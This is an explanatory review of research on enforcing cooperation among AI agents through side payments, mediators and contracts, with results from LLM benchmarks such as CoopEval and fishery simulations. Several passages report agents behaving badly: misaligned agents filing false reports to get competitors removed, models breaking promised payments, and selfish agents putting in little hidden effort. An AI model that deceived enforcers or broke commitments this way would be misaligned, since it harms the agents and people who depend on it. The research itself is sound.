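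With this trick, Ann earns the temptation payoff T but has to raise Bob's payoff from S to slightly more than P, so she gains if T + S − P is greater than R, her payoff when both cooperate. In the public-good game, T + S − P is 4 − 1 − 0 = 3 and R is 2, so she gains. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, T + S − P is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, which is no better than cooperating.

Side payments can even spoil a game that already had a good outcome. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In the best outcome, which is already an equilibrium, the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, for payoffs of 1 and 2. Suppose the first driver promises to pay the second 20 if exactly this happens. Swerving is now a terrible choice for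 the first driver, who will go straight, so the second has to swerve. The payoffs become 2 and 0, so the first driver gains 1 while the second loses 2, and the first never has to pay the 20.

Jackson and Wilkie find that promises lead to efficient outcomes in some games, including some in which people share a common resource and some in which firms compete on price. "Efficient" here means efficient for the players only, so for competing firms it means high joint profits, even if their customers pay more.

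These results seem to conflict with those of Christoffersen and colleagues, who need a rich set of contracts, and of Haupt and colleagues, who find that a richer set is better. Jackson and Wilkie find that a rich set causes the trouble. Earlier economists had shown that people could fund public goods efficiently by promising to match each other's contributions, but their models allowed only a few kinds of promise. Once players can promise anything, they prefer promises like Ann's.

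The difference is that without a veto, each player can change the other's incentives without consent. With a single proposer and a veto, Bob would reject Ann's scheme, because it leaves him with 0.1 when he could propose or wait for something better. More exactly, the scheme could not trap him after he had made a promise of his own, because neither promise would bind until both players had agreed to the whole package. A platform that lets agents bind themselves should therefore enforce agreements that every affected agent has accepted, and be wary of enforcing one-sided promises.

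### Smaller promises, and promises between people

Geffner and colleagues look for a procedure that keeps the flexibility of side payments but avoids the damage they can cause. Players promise payments in rounds, and in each round a player can promise only a small, fixed amount for any outcome. After each round, everyone votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, all the players play the game with the promises made so far.

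They illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose A or B:

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Without payments, both players choose A. Both choosing B would give a total of 7, but the second player would get −3. If the first player can make one unrestricted promise, it only needs to offer the second player 1 if both choose B. The second player then gets −2 and would also get −2 by switching to A, so it has no reason to switch. Both choosing B is now an equilibrium, but it leaves the second player worse off than without payments.

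Now suppose promises can grow by at most 1 per round. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second 1 more if both choose B. The negotiation then ends and both choose B, so the first player gets 10 − 6 = 4 and the second gets −3 + 6 = 3. If either departs from this plan, they stop negotiating and both choose A, which gives them nothing. The limit makes this threat believable, because neither player can promise enough in one round to stop (A, A) from being an equilibrium.

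Geffner and colleagues prove that the step-by-step procedure can improve on almost any equilibrium of a finite game. If a way of sharing the largest possible total payoff leaves every player strictly better off than in that equilibrium, some equilibrium of the procedure produces it. Unlike the theorem with a single proposer, this result allows an even split. But it shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and the procedure can have bad ones too. Geffner and colleagues think players will usually avoid these, especially if a default such as an equal split applies when they haven't agreed on anything else.

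For myopic agents, the procedure has a drawback: it relies on a threat about what will happen later in the negotiation. Agents no longer need patience between encounters, but they still need it within one. An episode-myopic agent could manage that if the whole negotiation fitted into its episode, but a step-myopic agent could not.

Changing the order of promises can also help. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, in two-player games, taking turns to make offers preserves more efficient equilibria of a certain type than making them at the same time.

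*Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) tested a restricted form of side payment in the laboratory. Before playing, each player could offer to pay the other for cooperating. No other promises were possible, so nobody could bind themselves as Ann did, and in theory self-interested players should have reached the efficient outcome. The results were encouraging but did not follow the theory exactly, apparently because players also cared about fairness and about cooperation for its own sake. Software agents trained only on their own reward might follow the theory more closely, but they would also lack whatever makes people cooperate when the payments are slightly wrong.

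### Handing over the decision

All of these schemes need someone to move money or reward after the players have acted. A mediator avoids this by acting for the players that delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable rule for the mediator is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The game then has three options:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
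|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns the same as defecting if the other player cooperates or defects, and 1 more if the other player delegates. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any other option and sometimes better. Both players defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player who is certain that the other will defect gains nothing by delegating instead. This equilibrium is fragile, because if there is any chance p that the other player delegates, delegating earns p more on average than defecting.

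A mediator's effect doesn't depend on the discount factor, as long as delegation and the resulting payoff fall within the same step. The players also don't need any assets, so a mediator is attractive for agents that could not pay a fine. Nobody has to find out afterwards who defected, because an agent that has delegated no longer controls its own action. However, the mediator must be able to take that action itself. It can set prices for two sellers or choose routes for two delivery robots, but it can't easily do a long piece of skilled work on an agent's behalf.

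The formal theory comes from *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009). According to Ivanov and colleagues, the paper shows that in any symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, some mediator can achieve the largest possible total payoff while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate to it. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mostly interested in a stricter requirement, that no group of players should gain by withdrawing together.

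### Training a mediator

The right rule for a mediator is easy to write down in the prisoner's dilemma, but nobody may know it in more complicated games, so Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by reinforcement learning alongside the agents it served. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own experience. They avoided the common shortcut of giving all agents the same network, because agents that share one might cooperate for that reason alone.

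In a prisoner's dilemma played once, agents without a mediator learned to defect almost always. With a mediator, each agent delegated to it about 96 per cent of the time, and when both did, it cooperated on their behalf 98 per cent of the time. The mediator's only goal was to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it.

With three agents, the mediator's goal of maximising its members' total payoff gave one agent a reason not to delegate. Each agent could contribute one unit to a fund, which was doubled and divided equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If only two agents delegate, the mediator still contributes for them, so they gain 1/3 each while the third gains 4/3 without contributing. Neither member benefits from leaving, because the mediator would then stop contributing and both would get nothing.

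Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints to the mediator's training. An agent that delegates should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by delegating. During training, the algorithm adjusts how much weight the mediator gives to each agent's reward until both constraints roughly hold. In the three-agent game, when only two agents delegate, the best rule is for the mediator to contribute 75 per cent of the time. The agent that stays out then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, which is what it would get by delegating. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time.

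The constraints made a much bigger difference with ten or 25 agents than with three. The scores below are average rewards, scaled so that 100 means everyone contributes:

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that only maximises its members' total | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 65.2 | 89.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 82.7 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.4 | 81.7 |

With ten agents, each unit an agent contributed returned only 0.2 to each of them, so a group needed more than five members to gain from contributing. Without the constraints, agents delegated only 16 per cent of the time, so groups that large would rarely have formed.

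Unlike a contract, a mediator also can't compensate an agent for a sacrifice. Ivanov and colleagues tested a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player had an extra option that gave the first player 5 and itself nothing. This total of 5 is the largest possible, compared with 4 from mutual cooperation. But the second player can get 1 by refusing to delegate and defecting, so it won't delegate to a mediator that always chooses the sacrifice. The best a mediator can do is choose the sacrifice half the time and mutual cooperation the other half, which gives the second player an average of 1 and the two players together an average of 4.5. The trained mediator chose the sacrifice 40 per cent of the time and reached a total of about 4.35. With a contract, the players could get the full 5, because the first could pay the second a little over 1 for the sacrifice.

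Ivanov and colleagues designed these small games so that the best outcome was known beforehand. The results show that agents can learn to trust a mediator with the right incentives, but they don't yet show that a mediator can work out what to do in a complicated market.

Mediators achieve more when agents delegate for longer. In a ten-turn version of the three-agent game, contributions increased what agents could invest later. The mediator with constraints scored 48 when agents could decide each turn whether to delegate, and 99 when they had to decide once for all ten turns. In the second case, the mediator without constraints scored 96.

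In a two-step prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the first step, then gives each of them 2 in the second. Mutual defection gives both agents 0 in each step. When the first agent could decide separately for each step, it delegated to the mediator in the first step only 1 per cent of the time. When it had to decide for both steps at once, it delegated 99 per cent of the time, accepting the loss of 1 in the first step to gain 2 in the second.

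Only an agent that counts the later gain will accept that bargain. The first agent gets −1 + 2δ from delegating for both steps, which is positive only if δ is above 1/2. An episode-myopic agent that gives full weight to both steps would agree, but a step-myopic agent would refuse. To get a step-myopic agent to delegate, a mediator has to make delegation worthwhile in every step, or someone has to pay the agent immediately for the steps in which it loses.

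## Do language-model agents cooperate more under enforcement than under repetition?

Christoffersen, Ivanov and their colleagues trained small neural networks that learned one game at a time. Most AI agents in use run on large language models, which can read a contract, argue about its terms or write one. For these agents, the most direct comparison of enforcement and repetition is CoopEval, the benchmark in which Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defect in single encounters. It keeps the models and games the same and changes only the arrangement meant to support cooperation.

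### The same games under six sets of rules

Six models took part: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its own points. It labelled the actions A0 and A1 and never named the game, so that models would have to reason rather than repeat a textbook answer. Every combination of models played every game three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

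One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps 1 point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half before the players share it equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

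Under repetition, the same players played together each round and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Under reputation, players changed partners every round. In one version they saw their new partner's recent record, and in a fuller version they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. With contracts and mediators, they played each game only once.

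Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators each allow a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation do too, if another round is likely enough. But everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all of these rules, as with the folk theorem.

The scores below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The columns for single games are converted from the average points that Tewolde and colleagues report.

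| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation (fuller version) | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
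| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best on average, followed by mediators. The gap between mediators and repetition is uncertain because results under repetition varied widely between games. Repetition did nearly as well as enforcement in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game. Enforcement's advantage comes almost entirely from the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

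Retaliation is harder to use in those two games. A player who stops contributing to the pot to punish one free-rider also hurts the third player, who may have done nothing wrong. In the traveller's dilemma, a single low price determines what both sellers earn. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also defected often in the first round of these games, before there was anything to retaliate against.

The trust game is weaker evidence for repetition than it looks. If the first player invests, the two payoffs add up to 20 whether the second player shares the proceeds or keeps everything. The average payoff depends only on how often the first player invests, so it can be high even when investors get nothing back.

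Reputation did much worse than repetition, and giving players more information made its results even worse. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models find some arrangements easier to understand than others. A contract spells out how the payoffs have changed, whereas a player looking at another player's record has to work out what it predicts and how to respond. If that is right, enforcement works better partly because it makes the good choice easier to see, which has little to do with patience.

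### Contracts that the models wrote themselves

Unlike the agents that Christoffersen and colleagues trained, the models in CoopEval had to work out for themselves what a contract should reward or penalise. Each player proposed a contract (or a mediator), and then all players voted for as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A contract took effect only if every player then accepted it, but each player could decide separately whether to delegate to a mediator.

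Most of the proposed contracts and mediators were good. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the contracts made cooperating weakly dominant, as did 81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder. Only 50 to 67 per cent of most models' contracts supported cooperation, although 83 per cent of Claude's did. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The share was lower in the other two games.

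A group needs only one good proposal that its voters recognise as good. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and players then accepted the winning contract even more often. Mediators scored lower than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma with a mediator, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 points, while the other models averaged between 1.75 and 2.08. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

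Some players can also do badly when the average is high. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 on the 0-to-1 scale, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. That result varied a lot between repetitions, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

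### When users switch to the models that earn more

These averages weight all six models equally, but people may stop using an agent that keeps losing money. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more against the current population. After 1,000 steps, the average score without any cooperative arrangement fell from 0.072 to 0.021, because the models that occasionally cooperated disappeared from the population. The score rose to 0.992 under repetition, 1.000 with mediators and 0.999 with contracts. They didn't run this test for reputation, because players in that setting don't meet in fixed match-ups.

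Repetition scored low in the mixed population largely because some models didn't cooperate reliably. Once these became rare, the remaining models cooperated almost as well under repetition as under enforcement. Enforcement is therefore most useful where strong and weak agents have to deal with each other, as on an open platform.

The simulation changed only how common each of the six models was. The models didn't learn, and nobody added one built to exploit the others. An agent trained to profit from badly written contracts could lead to a very different result.

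### What the scores show about patience

Players in the contract and mediator games had no later rounds in which to retaliate, yet the average score rose from 0.07 to between 0.70 and 0.80. This is good evidence that enforcement can replace repeated play for language models, but weaker evidence about myopic agents, because nobody had trained these models to ignore the future. The models also had to propose, vote and accept before they played, and a step-myopic agent would have no reason to do any of that well.

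Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability (the chance of another round), but only in the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where 1 means universal defection and 2 means full cooperation, the average payoff under repetition was 1.864 at a probability of 0.7, 1.770 at 0.8 and 1.840 at 0.9. Cooperation is an equilibrium in this game at any continuation probability above 1/2, so theory predicts little change between 0.7 and 0.9, and the similar payoffs don't show that patience makes no difference to language models. A test below 1/2, at 0.3 or 0.4, would have been far more informative.

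Under reputation, agents seemed to earn less when further rounds were more likely. With the simpler version of reputation, the average payoff fell from 1.536 to 1.407 and then 1.321 as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9. A higher chance of future rounds should make cooperation more attractive, and Tewolde and colleagues call the result counterintuitive.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested older models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the last of which makes the expected future very short. Gemini became less forgiving at 25 per cent and defected unconditionally at 75 per cent, as theory would suggest. OpenAI's models, however, became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent.

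*Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) found another irregular pattern in a repeated trust game with continuation probabilities from 0.70 to 0.95. Earnings peaked at about 0.925 for most models. Above that, a longer expected game helped some models and hurt others.

Language models respond to the prospect of future rounds, but inconsistently. A designer therefore can't rely on telling a model how long a relationship will last, which is an argument for enforcement. For the same reason, describing a short future in a prompt is a poor substitute for training a model to be myopic. A proper test of whether contracts can replace patience would train some agents to ignore later rounds and others to value them, then give both groups the same contracts.

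### Longer games and less reliable rules

Tewolde warns that CoopEval compares particular implementations in stylised games. The voting stage may explain some of the success of contracts and mediators, and reputation might have worked better if the players could have agreed on how to interpret each other's records. Enforcement also never fails in CoopEval, where every payment arrives and the mediator always follows its published rule. By contrast, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), misaligned agents filed false reports to get competitors removed when any report led to removal.

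In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tried contracts in a longer task. Two copies of the same model crossed a board, paying a chip of the right colour to enter each square. One held red chips and the other blue, so on many boards at least one player needed help. Players could promise to pay for some of each other's moves, but without a contract they broke an average of 32 per cent of these promises when payment fell due. The rate was 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

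When the players could negotiate contracts that a program then enforced, their joint reward rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's reward rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's reward did not rise significantly. Theory predicts the opposite, that a self-interested player with the better bargaining position would gain more. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to spot the more profitable deals and settled for balanced ones.

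Results depended heavily on how the contract was written. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model decided at every turn whether it covered the next move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46 per cent of the time with these contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 79 per cent with a program-enforced one. Both types of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish. But players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer of the extra trades they needed, apparently because they thought the contract already covered everything. Most models played each board only once, and none played against a different model, so the exact figures may not hold in other settings.

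### Enforcing rules in a shared fishery

Two studies used a simulated fishery in which several agents fish the same lake over many rounds and the fish they leave reproduce. The agents already interact repeatedly and can talk to each other, so any benefit from enforcement comes on top of repetition.

In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, agents fished from a shared lake. One greedy outsider destroyed cooperation, and the fish ran out within two or three rounds. Social pressure generally failed to prevent this. The agents were then allowed to vote to sanction a member, and a majority vote immediately returned that member's catch to the lake. Outcomes improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families.

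Ejecting the outsider was less effective, as was returning the catch after a delay. The delay may have mattered because fish returned at once can breed, whereas fish returned late may arrive after the lake has collapsed. This explanation is simpler than impatience, though the result does resemble the effect of a late fine on an impatient agent. Similarly, ejecting an agent stops it from taking more but doesn't replace what it has taken. Returning the catch repairs the damage even if the outsider doesn't respond to incentives, an advantage over any penalty that works only by deterrence.

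Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it, so persuasion, like enforcement, can work. But the operator of a platform open to many models can't assume that users will bring persuasive ones.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, with each agent needing seven fish per round to survive. The agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced whatever passed. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent. This is encouraging but could be chance, since the difference wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

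Laws hardly helped when fish were scarce. In the harshest version, where the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, the same measure rose from 0 to 2.5 per cent. The agents often proposed removing a member, but across all versions they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named someone to remove. Votes also depended heavily on how a law was presented. In a controlled test, voters approved a removal law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody.

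Enforcement was perfect here too, but it couldn't help with a law the agents had rejected. Contracts have the same limit. An agent that would lose from a contract will veto it unless the others compensate it, and in the scarce lake they had little to offer. When Rehm gave the agents a stock of resources to distribute, they rarely proposed removing anyone and avoided starvation in 27.5 per cent of runs.

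### When nobody is trying to cheat

In all of these games, players can gain by taking advantage of others. Agents also fail each other for more ordinary reasons. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) show this in *Worse Together* with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6. They created 77 scenarios in which people shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes. In some runs, each person had a separate agent, and in others a single coordinator served everyone.

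The coordinator usually did better than the separate agents, even when those agents could message each other. With the computing budget, separate agents based on Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 per cent. In the merge queue, the figures were 81 and 92 per cent. The coordinator resembles a mediator to which everyone has delegated, so the gap suggests how much delegation could improve results in practical work. But the users had to share the coordinator, so the experiment can't show whether self-interested agents would choose to delegate. It also didn't test repeated dealings.

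Much of the gap came from agents that did too little or acted too soon. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16 members, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders and bookings, one person had a special request that the final order was supposed to honour. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47 to 67 per cent of the time when it ordered. Neither a fine for ignoring the request nor the threat of retaliation would do much to help an agent that hadn't read it yet.

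A platform rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and bookings with this rule, Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73 per cent of reruns, compared with 46 per cent when nothing was changed. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. In another test, written house rules against checking out early improved results, but the separate agents still did much worse than the coordinator.

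At the clinic, though, instructions were enough. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate for Opus 5's separate agents rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator without the instructions. Unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma, these agents had little to gain by ignoring the instructions.

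## Which wanted cooperation can enforcement not reach?

When agents can gain by ignoring an instruction, an enforcer can penalise them only for what it can prove. People often want qualities such as care or good judgement from a partner, and these are very hard to prove.

### Turning up without trying

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, give the example of two firms whose AI agents build a piece of software together. Suppose each agent can work carefully, work carelessly, or stay away and still use whatever the other produces, with these payoffs:

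| | Other careful | Other careless | Other absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Absent** | 4, −1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Staying away always beats the next best choice by 1, so without a contract both agents stay away and earn nothing. But the project's logs record who took part, so the firms can agree on a fine for absence, and any fine above 1 gets both agents to take part. That leaves the first two rows and columns, which form a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents work carelessly and earn 1 each, half of what they would earn if both worked carefully. A bigger fine for absence would not change this.

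The agents may well recognise careless work, since each can read the other's code, but to fine it too, a court or platform would have to tell it apart from careful work that turned out badly. Economists, including Oliver Hart and John Moore, whom Huang and colleagues cite, therefore distinguish what is observable (the parties can see it) from what is verifiable (they can prove it to an enforcer).

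In the earlier formula, the deterrent effect of a fine F is (q − w)F, where q is the chance that the enforcer fines a defector and w the chance that it fines a cooperator. If careful and careless work leave the same evidence, q equals w and no fine can deter careless work. Slightly better evidence may not be worth using either. If a test flagged 30 per cent of careless work and 20 per cent of careful work, a fine large enough to deter myopic agents would cost careful ones, on average, twice what they gain by cooperating, unless each fine went to the other agent.

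### What contracts leave out

Contracts often omit even behaviour that could be proved. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons and argue that most apply equally to the reward functions that developers write for AI systems. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People can't think of everything, and an unlikely event may not be worth covering. Enforcing each extra clause also takes evidence, and each one gives the parties something new to dispute. Some parties leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate then or let a court decide.

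Language models ought to make contracts easier to draft, but so far they haven't made good use of this. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate catering contracts in pairs. In some versions, prices, spoilage and lost deliveries varied unpredictably. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but none of the contracts had a clause for what to do if something went wrong. In one of the least predictable versions, only three of the nine pairings agreed on contracts that left both sides better off on average. When prompted, the models added such clauses, but these did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

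Among people, law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid to carry boxes across a room and finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker will walk around it because breaking it could mean losing money or the job. A robot whose reward depends only on moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to work out these unwritten terms. If they could, an enforcer might penalise breaking the vase even if nobody had foreseen it, but would still have to prove who broke it.

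### A theorem with a strong assumption

An enforcer may also be unable to tell which situation the agents are in. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month multiply by 1.5 in poor months and 2.5 in good ones. If the lake starts full, agents can catch about 33 tons in a poor month or 60 in a good one and it will still refill. If the agents can tell the months apart but the enforcer can't, the contract has to set the same limit for both. A limit of 33 wastes 27 tons in good months, while a limit of 60 lets the lake shrink from 100 to 60 in a poor one.

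Huang and colleagues describe any contract as a set of rules that must treat some situations alike. They call a group of such situations "incontractible" if no single set of actions is best in all of them. Their main theorem is that, under a further assumption, every contract leaves self-interested agents with less total welfare on average than they could have had.

The proof follows almost directly from that assumption, which is that under any available contract, there is a positive probability of situations in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium for self-interested agents. The agents must fall short of the best outcome in those situations and can't exceed it in the others, so their average must be lower than the best possible average.

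The loss can also be very small under the theorem. Huang and colleagues prove that it is at least the probability of the least likely situation times the smallest amount by which any outcome falls short of the best. If those are 1 per cent and 1 point, the theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.01 points.

Two supporting results are more informative because they show when the assumption holds. In one, an agent can defect without changing the evidence, as in the software project. Any fine or reward is then the same either way, so it can't affect the agent's choice. In the other, the gain from defecting exceeds the largest available penalty, which is the problem of agents with nothing to lose. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply if a contract can cover everything or if payments are unlimited. It is therefore compatible with the theorem about formal contracts, which assumed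 that everyone could observe the situation and all actions.

Some economists have doubted that gaps of this kind matter much. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that parties could write a contract about payoffs alone, without describing the events behind them, if they can forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Critics, including Hart and Moore, question whether parties can rule out renegotiation. Ruling it out might be easier for software agents than for people, because a platform can block changes to a contract once it is running, but forecasting the payoffs would still be hard.

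### Hidden effort and a shared lake

Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in 27,000 single-round games. In half of the games, each player chose an action that everyone could see, such as enforcing or relaxing safeguards, and a level of effort that nobody else could see. The games were prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too but leaves a player worse off otherwise. Some models were told to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some were told neither. They played without a contract, with an unenforced agreement in ordinary language, or with a contract that a program enforced. The contracts could cover only the visible action.

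The figures below are the percentages of hidden-effort games in which the players reached the best total payoff, averaged over the five models:

| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, selfish | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, neither | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, group | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, selfish | 15 | 17 | 32 |
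| Stag hunt, neither | 28 | 94 | 82 |
| Stag hunt, group | 100 | 100 | 98 |

As the theory predicts, selfish agents under enforced contracts chose the cooperative action 82 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and 98 per cent in the stag hunt, but often put in little effort. In games without hidden effort, enforced contracts left a gap of only 16 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

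Models with neither instruction did about as well under an unenforced agreement as under an enforced one. An example prompt printed by Huang and colleagues includes an instruction to honour the commitment, which may explain much of this result. Still, the large gap appears only in models instructed to be selfish.

Players can also lose very little by missing the best outcome in these games. If we apply Huang and colleagues' recipe to the standard payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a contract forces both players to cooperate visibly, each gets 1.83 when both make a high effort and 1.5 when neither does. If only one does, that player gets 1.58 and the other gets 2. A player therefore gains from slacking only when the other makes a high effort, so the two can settle on an outcome where only one does. Their total is then 3.58, only 2 per cent below the best total of 3.67. In practice, the selfish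 models lost more. Under enforced contracts in the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 63 per cent of what group-minded models earned with no contract, partly because some still defected openly.

The second experiment used a lake where five agents could fish for up to 12 months. In one version the fish predictably doubled every month, so each agent could sustainably catch 10 tons a month, or 600 tons in total over the 12 months. In the other, growth varied at random. Replacing five selfish agents with five group-minded ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons and made the fish stock last about four months longer. Unenforced agreements added about 30 tons.

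Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons in the predictable version. The agents set their limits too low and rarely raised them. One contract written by GPT-4o agents allowed each agent only 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When a contract was clearly inefficient, agents renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. The agents could have written the ideal rule for this lake, so the loss is evidence of poor drafting and doesn't support the theorem.

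### Agents that care about their partners

Huang and colleagues conclude that developers should build prosocial agents, which give weight to other agents' payoffs as well as their own. Suppose an agent in the software project gives its partner's payoff a weight α relative to its own. If the partner works carefully, careful work is worth 2 + 2α to the agent and careless work is worth 3, so the agent works carefully if α is at least 1/2. The threshold is the same if the partner is careless. Without the contract's fine for absence, staying away would be worth 4 − α, and two careful agents would need an α of at least 2/3 to keep working carefully. The contract therefore lowers the α they need from 2/3 to 1/2.

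This concern doesn't require patience, because everything the agent cares about happens in the current round. It also doesn't require an enforcer to see effort, though the agent must know what would help. Prosocial agents could therefore supply some of the cooperation that contracts can't enforce, even when δ = 0.

However, selfish partners can exploit prosocial agents. An agent with α above 1/2 keeps working carefully for a careless partner and earns 0 while the partner earns 3. A firm that cares only about profit would rather send a selfish agent, whatever the other firm sends, so the firms face the same prisoner's dilemma when they choose their agents. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even one selfish agent can make a shared resource collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect each other's code before agreeing to work together. Inspection might reveal a prosocial instruction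 in a prompt, like those in their experiments, but values that come from training would be much harder to check.

It also matters whose payoffs the agent counts. Two sellers that care about each other's profits have a reason to keep prices high, even if neither is patient. The total payoff in Huang and colleagues' games covers only the players, but for agents that trade in a market, it would have to include customers too.

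### Promises for the sake of future business

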